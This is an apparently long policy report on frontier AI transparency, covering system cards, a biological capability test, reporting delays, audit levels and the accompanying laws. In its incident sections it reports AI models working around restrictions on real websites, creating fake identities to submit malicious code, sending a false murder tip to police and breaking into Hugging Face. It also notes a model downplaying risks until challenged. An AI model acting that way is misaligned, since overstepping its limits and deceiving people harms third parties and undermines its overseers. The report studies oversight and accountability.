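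Some companies also keep standing web pages. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub holds its system cards and shorter documents about smaller changes. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Having these documents in one place makes it easier to follow a test from one model to the next. But a company can easily edit a web page, so readers need a dated list of changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 lists corrections the company made two days after publication to mislabelled charts and a wrong setting in one result.

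### A biological test, step by step

Anthropic's September card shows how a company uses test scores to make a decision. The company had to judge whether Mythos 5.1 crossed the threshold, described earlier, for replacing the experts who can design new biological or chemical weapons. It tests the model on skills that a weapon designer would need, because it can't have someone build a weapon to find out.

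One of those skills is designing biological sequences. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied a set of RNA sequences, each with a laboratory measurement. The model isn't told what was measured. It has to work out which features go with high values, predict the values for sequences it hasn't seen, and then design new sequences that score as high as possible. Dyno has not published the data, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

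Dyno had set the same problem to 57 people since 2018, all from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 had two hours to run its tools, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens, and it made eight attempts. Dyno graded the results by the same standard it had used for the people. The prediction score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the sequences perfectly and around 0 if it ranks them at random. The design score was the true value of the best sequence the model proposed.

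Anthropic compared a model's average score with two benchmarks, the 75th percentile of the 57 human participants and the best participant's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the first benchmark on both prediction and design. One of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best participant, but its average apparently did not. Anthropic concluded that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers". That is fair if "top" means the top tenth, since the model's prediction score was above the 90th percentile.

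Even so, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. The company treats the RNA test as an early sign that is "necessary but insufficient", because a weapon designer also has to choose a workable project, plan the laboratory work and notice when something is going wrong. To judge those abilities, it had specialists work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and no specialist gave it a 4. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and that it told users not to worry about real obstacles until they challenged it.

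Another exercise pointed the other way. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap, though specialists kept a modest edge. This is uncomfortably close to what the threshold describes, although planning a defence on paper is very different from making a weapon.

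The specialists also generally used an earlier version of the model with its usual refusals removed, and Anthropic suspected that this version had somewhat worse judgement than the released one. If so, the specialists may have underrated the released model. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence. It kept the wider biological safeguards it had introduced with Mythos 5, although it had not concluded that either model crossed the threshold.

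### What a reader would need to check it

To check the RNA result, a reader would need the sequences, the model's answers and the scores of the 57 people. Publishing the sequences would spoil the test, because later models might train on them. OpenAI has the same problem. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. Keeping the data secret makes the score more meaningful but harder to verify. A trusted outside body could hold the data and rerun the test.

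Readers would also want to know whether the results show the model's full ability. In a second version of the RNA test, Anthropic gave the models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But Anthropic changed the time, tokens and examples all at once, so it is unclear which of them helped. It is also unclear how well the model would have done with an even larger budget.

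The most serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't say which expert ratings would put a model over the threshold, although it states a benchmark for each automated test. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi mentioned earlier, made the same complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about the next card, from November. Graders of a similar exercise estimated that reproducing the teams' plans without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have crossed it. If Anthropic had written down beforehand that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 would cross the threshold, readers could see how close each model came and would notice if the company changed the threshold.

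McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of this kind. They argued that companies often publish too little for outsiders to judge the quality of a biological or chemical evaluation. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories, which cover the test's relevance to a real threat, its design and grading, the effort made to get the model to perform well, the model's results, human results on the same test, and the company's interpretation of the results. Developers can use it as a checklist, and critics can use it to grade a finished report. It includes sample answers that show exemplary reporting.

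Anthropic's account of the RNA test is quite good by those categories. The company explains the link to weapons, gives the model's budget and number of attempts, and compares the model with people. The account is weakest on interpretation, because the step from the scores to the final decision depends on ratings from a small panel and has no stated cut-off.

STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, so a fully documented bad test could score highly. But others need good documentation to see that a test is bad. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three model reports from spring 2025. The companies had already written down many of the details missing from these reports, since the paper notes that developers were giving them to selected outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes.

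### Three late or missing reports in 2025

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to paying subscribers on March 25, 2025, and to free users within a week, but published no model card until April 16. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Critics replied that the public was already using the model. They also criticized the card, which was six pages long and gave little detail on dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them.

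OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". A month later the company posted some of its safety scores on a web page. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, called system cards the industry's main tool for explaining what testing a company had done.

OpenAI's explanation has some basis in the White House commitments of 2023. They don't require a report on a model less capable than the best on the market, at least on the looser reading of "current" frontier. But less capable models can also have problems worth reporting. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 was one of the two OpenAI models that concerned Anthropic most.

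xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, also without a report. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, but their own employers had published cards for most of their major models. xAI did not explain the delay publicly, although its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The model card is dated August 20.

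It is hard to think of a good reason for waiting six weeks after a model's release to publish the report on its tests. If the company finished testing before the release, it already had the results on launch day and only had to write them up. Otherwise, it released the model before the tests were finished, which is much worse. Outsiders can't tell which happened until the report appears.

### How promptly the companies reported in 2026

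OpenAI published documentation far more promptly in late 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, had finished its assessment four days earlier and published a summary on December 2, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In October, OpenAI also published documents for two smaller updates, a change from its position on GPT-4.1.

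Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5 on the day it released the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, and Mowshowitz was reviewing the card two days later.

| Model | Release | First card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| **GPT-4.1** | April 14, 2025 | None | |
| **Grok 4** | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
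| **Claude Mythos 5** | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | None |
| **Claude Mythos 5.2** | November 9, 2026 | By November 11, 2026 | Two days at most |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | November 17, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | None |

Google and xAI had also improved by November 2025, when they published cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 at launch. That doesn't show that they stayed prompt through 2026, or that the cards were thorough. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The analysis assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, but does not evaluate the models themselves.

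### When a model stays inside the company

A card published on release day is on time only if release means the start of sales. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January, gives it to its own staff in February, lets selected partners use it in April and sells it from June. The table above would show no delay for a card published in June, although staff would already have used the model for four months to write code and handle company data. Under the same definition, no card would be due if the lab never sold the model.

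Google's defence of Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on a similar distinction, between an experimental release and a general one. By contrast, Anthropic published a full card for Mythos Preview in April 2026, even though only selected organisations could use the model. It reported results on weapons and autonomy much as it would have for a public product. That is a good precedent, because a model that can find serious software flaws is dangerous whether or not it is on general sale.

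The public gets less information about models that only staff use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6.2 each have a section on internal deployment, but the public can't read it until OpenAI publishes the card. The main advantage of Anthropic's risk reports over system cards is that they don't have to wait for a product launch. The reports also describe the review a model goes through before staff can use it.

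One solution would be to start the clock at the first serious use by anyone, including employees. A lab might object that this would reveal unfinished products to competitors, but it could address most of this concern by publishing the results without the model's name or planned release date, as Anthropic apparently does with Model 2.

### Three editions of a transparency index

System cards mostly cover safety tests. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers much more. Its first edition, in October 2023, scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-two covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 33 covered the model itself, and 35 covered how the company distributes it and what happens to users.

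| Edition | Companies | Mean score out of 100 | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2023** | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| **May 2024** | 14 | 58 | The BigCode project (Hugging Face and ServiceNow), 85 | Adobe, 33 |
| **December 2025** | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |

The method changed each time, so the scores are not good evidence of a big improvement followed by a collapse. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed things they had never published before. The researchers approached 19 companies that year but scored only those that agreed to take part, so the five that declined could not lower the average.

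The 2025 edition again included companies that sent no information. It also added companies such as xAI, Midjourney and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and used tougher indicators. All of this would have lowered the mean score even if no company had become more secretive.

Some companies probably became more secretive, or at least failed to keep up. Meta had the highest score in 2023 but got only 31 in 2025, when the indicators were tougher. On those same indicators, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The frontier labs could evidently have disclosed far more, though IBM had less to lose from disclosure because it isn't competing to build the most capable model.

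A high score on this index doesn't mean that a company is safe, because a lab could get credit for disclosing its electricity use and still be careless about weapons risks. Anthropic's 200-page cards add less to its score than a reader might expect, since many of the indicators concern data, labour and the effects on users.

### Accidents, and how long the public waited

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported on October 26 that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. The institute said no harm resulted. The institute and the company published their detailed accounts in October, about three months after the event.

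By then, Anthropic had published a wider report of its own, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, dated October 9. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

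In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was caught as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police had reason to be annoyed. A false tip about a murder can waste detectives' time or put suspicion on an innocent person, and they could have dealt with this one in minutes had they known it was false. Anthropic may have needed weeks to investigate all the incidents before publishing a reliable report, but it could have told the police about the tip without waiting for that report. A company can notify the people affected as soon as it knows about a problem and explain the cause publicly later.

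OpenAI noticed its September incident, described earlier, within 15 minutes, but did not publish its detailed account until November 18, roughly two months later.

The comparison is slightly too favorable to OpenAI, which had tightened its monitoring only weeks before, after the Hugging Face breach. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small, older model, which a lab could easily miss if it concentrates its monitoring on its most capable systems. OpenAI requires monitoring only above a certain level of capability, so it might miss a small model too.

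Disclosures like these can change a company's view of its risks. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The change is small and the scale is vague, but Anthropic repeated the higher estimate in the card it published with a new product.

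Companies that disclose incidents also look worse than those that don't. By autumn 2026, the public knew of several accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI and of one at Meta. A lab that has published no incidents may have better controls, or it may not be looking for them.

### Good and bad reasons to withhold

Security is the best reason for a lab to withhold information. A detailed biological test result could help someone make a weapon, and an exact description of how a lab protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, accept this argument for security practices, and add that a company may have no authority to reveal what it has shared with governments or other companies. But they think companies could probably publish some further information without harming their finances,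 reputation or security. The date of an incident, the number of experts on a panel and the score that would trigger a threshold seem to be examples.

Trade secrets are a harder case because they sometimes include the evidence that matters. Anthropic says its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, a doubling that would cross its research threshold, but it has redacted many of those measures from the public risk report. Mowshowitz recounts that in November METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic and METR may not be measuring quite the same thing, but an outside estimate that close to the threshold is a strong reason to let an independent reviewer see the redacted figures. If the reviewer confirmed that Anthropic's conclusion was sound, competitors would learn little from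 that.

Legal risk gets less public attention, but it is probably a major concern for a company's lawyers. A frank incident report, or a system card that turns out to be wrong, can become evidence in a lawsuit. The subscribers who sued four labs in September based their complaint on public statements, which has probably made lawyers more wary of candid disclosure.

Hiding an accident also carries legal risks. The company looks worse if a court later finds out, and new laws set deadlines for reporting some serious incidents. Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. Labs could get similar protection for promptly reporting near-misses. The protection shouldn't cover a company that fails to tell the police when it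 knows its model has sent them a false murder tip.

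## Who checks what the companies say

OpenAI's 35-second limit for stopping a research model is precise, but nobody outside the company can check it without seeing the control room at work. Anyone could confirm that the company published the GPT-6.2 Astra system card on release day, but publishing a claim only discloses it. To verify it, somebody else has to examine the evidence, and a long, detailed report can be as hard to verify as a short one.

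Companies can't publish all the evidence behind their claims, because some of it has to stay secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts examine the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with a company's books. Its co-authors include staff at METR and Apollo Research, which test models and would probably get more work if labs took this advice.

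### From a company's word to its logs

Suppose a lab says its safeguards stop people from getting help with pathogens and that it monitors every training run of its most capable models. The ways of checking these claims can be ranked by how much the lab must show an outsider.

The company's own word is the weakest evidence. It has some value, since regulators can pursue a company that deceives its customers, but it doesn't show that either claim is true.

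A reviewer who reads a company's draft safety report can catch contradictions, weak reasoning and missing tests. METR did this in 2025 for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A reviewer who sees the unredacted text can also tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable. But the reviewer can't determine whether the tests took place as described or whether the company left out a model.

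A tester who can use the model can check the safeguards directly. One harmful request that gets through proves the first claim false, but proving it true is much harder. If a tester makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, criminals who made 10,000 similar attempts would succeed about 100 times, and they might also think of a method the tester didn't. The tester learns almost nothing about the second claim, because a model's answers don't show whether anyone monitored its training.

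To check that, someone has to look inside the company. An auditor can interview engineers, read logs and compare the list of training runs with records of computing power, which could reveal a large run missing from the list, though a lab could falsify its logs. Auditors also rarely have time to look at everything. If a lab did 200 runs and failed to monitor four, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about a 35 percent chance of finding any of the four. At that chance of detection, the penalty in the two-lab game would have to be nearly three times the gain from cutting corners to deter a lab.

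### What government testers can see

The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has far less. Both have agreements with the companies to test models before release, and sometimes get deeper access than private testers. In some cases this access has included internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

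The British institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers, including the evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking ability described earlier. But it has no legal power to demand a model or block a release.

The institute's access to American models also depends on the US government. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release. It dropped that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

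In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and CAISI renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand* reports that CAISI planned to test versions with guardrails removed. This matters because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done what the tester asked.

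The government did not disclose the details of these agreements, so outsiders can't tell how long CAISI has with each model, what it may publish, or what a company must do about a bad result. Before the arrangements changed in June, Tom's Hardware noted that the United States had no legal authority to require such reviews.

### Can Washington stop a release?

In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order expressly creates no licence or permit for releasing a model, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Within weeks, however, the administration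 had held back models from two leading labs.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Days later, it took both offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, presumably because the company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. O'Brien (2026) describes this as effectively a ban in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. On June 26, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

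That same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two White House offices had asked for the staggered release, according to Quartz (2026), and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", beginning with 20 partners. OpenAI said publicly that this should not become the long-term default. David Sacks also objected, warning that the restrictions undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

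The government can therefore stop a release in practice, even though the review was voluntary. It stopped Anthropic's with a directive and OpenAI's with a request. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen its main competitor take two products off the market.

In July, a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases. The same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the latest models. Both accounts could be accurate if a company can release a model when it likes but can't choose its first customers.

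### The secret review framework

The administration finished a framework for the reviews in August but showed it only to participating companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. People briefed on the text told Axios that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks.

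A developer works with the government to find out whether its model qualifies, and can then submit it for testing. The tests measure hacking ability, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The process for measuring that ability and the threshold for including a model in the programme are both classified. The government will share the threshold only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A dangerous biological capability alone would apparently not qualify a model for this programme, though CAISI's own testing covers biological and chemical risks.

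The White House framework for testing AI models originally excluded open models, but by mid-August the administration was reportedly preparing to include powerful ones (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the administration to publish the text. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview of the framework (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The text was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

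Under the published terms, a company in late 2026 chooses whether to submit a model and needs no permit to release it. It is unclear what happens after a bad result, or whether the government reviewed Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra before they came out in November. The administration has meanwhile taken a sterner tone. In October its AI task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

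A classified review may catch a dangerous model, but it gives customers and competitors little reason to trust a model that passes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which models it tested, for how long, and whether it asked for changes.

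### The terms private testers work under

A few small organisations do most of the private testing. METR is known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests biological risks. Brundage and colleagues found that such groups generally rely on both philanthropy and payments from the labs.

METR has said that it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, although it uses free model access and computing credits. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay outside testers and never makes the payment depend on the results. These rules are sensible, but they don't remove the pressure on testers, because a group that embarrasses a lab may not get the early access to the next model that it needs to do its job.

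Testers rarely get more than a few weeks, and often get only days. SecureBio finished its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the release, which left OpenAI little time to fix anything serious. Most testers can only send requests and read the answers. Some also face low usage limits, or find that the company has changed the model partway through testing, which invalidates the earlier results. Companies often won't promise to keep the test questions out of their training data.

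The contracts are usually confidential, so readers seldom know who edited the findings. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. A company has fair reasons to review a draft, such as correcting errors, and its lawyers might reasonably check for confidential information, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's image. Google DeepMind often reports that outsiders tested its models without naming the testers, so readers can't ask them whether they agree with the summary.

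Eight organisations, including METR and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on better terms for testing. Under its first standard, testers choose their own methods and must disclose conflicts of interest, and their payment can't depend on the results. A lab could accept these three terms without revealing trade secrets.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can involve three weeks with one model or years inside a company, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

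| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, limited** | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice; undisclosed models |
| **2, moderate** | Months | Some model internals, logs, incident records and staff | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs |
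| **3, high** | Several years | All models and any relevant decision or employee | Most concealment; major undisclosed runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| **4, very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and sites, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

By their rough estimate, a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 costs $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 1 the best existing practice and expected level 2 to be possible by the middle of the year. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 still needed new technology, such as reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing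 power.

Even a careful audit can mislead if it covers only one product. An auditor who examined ChatGPT last spring might have found no problems, but would have missed the test environment from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor who looked only at Anthropic's flagship model would have missed Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent the false murder tip. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, including its internal models, computing hardware and decision-making.

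Audits also go out of date. If an auditor approves a filter in January and the company loosens it in February, the certificate no longer describes the product. Under the proposal, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and would be downgraded or suspended when one of those conditions changes.

### Applying the levels to the accord

The six signatories of the White House accord are to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, as Stan reported. Under the accord, an "auditor or evaluator" is to assess whether a company's controls work during training and deployment. A company could hire a firm to test one model for three weeks and say it had complied. That would be a level 1 audit at best and could not show whether the controls on internal models work.

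Level 2 is the lowest level that fits the accord's wording, because the auditor would need logs, incident records and interviews with staff. Cost doesn't justify choosing a lower level, since $1 million is a tiny fraction of what it costs to develop a leading model.

An auditor hired in December may have no finished standard to audit against, because the companies' minimum standards for their controls aren't due until a month later. A company might ask the auditor to help write its standard, since the auditor probably has good advice, but the auditor would later be judging its own work. For much the same reason, financial auditors face limits on consulting for the companies they audit.

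When a company announces its auditor, outsiders learn little from the name alone. They also need to know the level of assurance, which parts of the company the audit covers, who pays for it, and whether the auditor can publish a conclusion the company dislikes. If the findings go only to the board, the directors will know more, but the public will still be relying on the company's word.

### Are there enough independent auditors?

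There are probably too few outside evaluators to carry out six thorough audits at once. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If each signatory needed a team of ten for several months, the six audits would require 60 people, more than METR's entire staff.

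Large accounting firms have many auditors and long experience with confidential records, but few specialists in deceptive models or virus research. One firm could lead the audit and hire specialist groups for the technical parts, as long as it took responsibility for the whole. With some training, academic researchers could also help meet the need for auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, also concludes that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

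Auditors' independence is harder to secure than their expertise. Many people who understand frontier models used to work at a lab and own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but letting other specialists take part if they disclose theirs. In other fields, auditors treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An evaluator with $8 million in income would reach 15 percent with a single $1.2 million audit.

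The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigning auditors to some factories at random, paying the auditors from a central fund and rechecking some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

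The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund achieved by itself. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model. Still, the frontier labs could easily pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. SAFA, the planned industry body that hopes to accredit auditors, would be a poor choice to run the fund unless people outside the labs controlled it.

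### Warnings from employees

Employees may already know what an auditor would need months to find, but speaking up can cost them money. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares at stake made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

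On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former AI workers published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid staff from criticising them over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. They also asked for protection for employees who make confidential information public after other channels have failed.

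"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from 2024, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers it raised broke no law. For example, an engineer who finds that a lab skipped a test it had promised to run may have discovered a broken voluntary commitment but no illegal act.

In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that offers staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. In its safety framework of the same month, Anthropic promised that no agreement with staff would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly, and set up an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework. California now also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But an internal channel works only if the people who receive the reports are willing to act,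 and staff who own shares still lose money if their warning hurts the company.

Neither company appears to have accepted the letter's last request. Their reluctance is understandable, because a leaked document could contain trade secrets or instructions that help an attacker, and the employee could be mistaken. It would be safer to tell an outside auditor, who can see confidential material and check whether the warning is true. The accord doesn't require companies to let staff contact the auditor privately, but a company could include that right in the contract it signs this month.

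## Which promises have become legal duties

The six signatories of the White House accord can choose how much their auditors see, because each company negotiates its own contract. A legislature could remove that choice. It could also let companies keep writing their own safety rules but punish any company that breaks its own. Some authorities can already punish a false promise without a new law.

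### Three ways a promise gains legal force

In 2023, some companies promised the White House that they would develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images. EU law has required clear labels and machine-readable markings on such content since August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). This duty also applies to companies that never made the promise.

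A statute can instead require each company to publish a policy and follow it. Since 2004, California's Online Privacy Protection Act has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and comply with it, but lets them decide most of what it says.

Authorities can also treat a false public statement as deception. In its first internet privacy case, in 1998, the Federal Trade Commission accused GeoCities, a web-hosting company, of misleading users about what it did with their personal information. The Securities and Exchange Commission protects investors in a similar way. In March 2024, two investment advisers agreed to pay it a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

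Suppose a lab's policy says that outsiders will test each new model for two weeks, and the lab releases one after three days of testing. If a statute requires two weeks of testing, the lab has broken it whatever its policy says. If the statute only requires companies to follow their own policies, the lab has still broken it, but could have avoided this by writing "three days" in its policy. In a deception case, the authority would have to show that the lab's statement was likely to mislead customers or investors about something that mattered to them.

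### What California's law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly holds companies to their own policies. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so SpaceX's revenue can put SpaceXAI over that threshold even if SpaceXAI's own sales are too small.

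A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must review it every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any.

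A company must publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as the report. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how outsiders were involved. The duty applies once third parties can use the model, unless they have access mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google could therefore no longer justify a late report by calling a public release "experimental", as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least for a model above the computing threshold.

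For models that only staff use, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public doesn't see them.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

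### Which accidents count

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. It covers the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not qualify. The breach of Hugging Face hurt nobody, as far as the public knows, so it would not fit these categories either.

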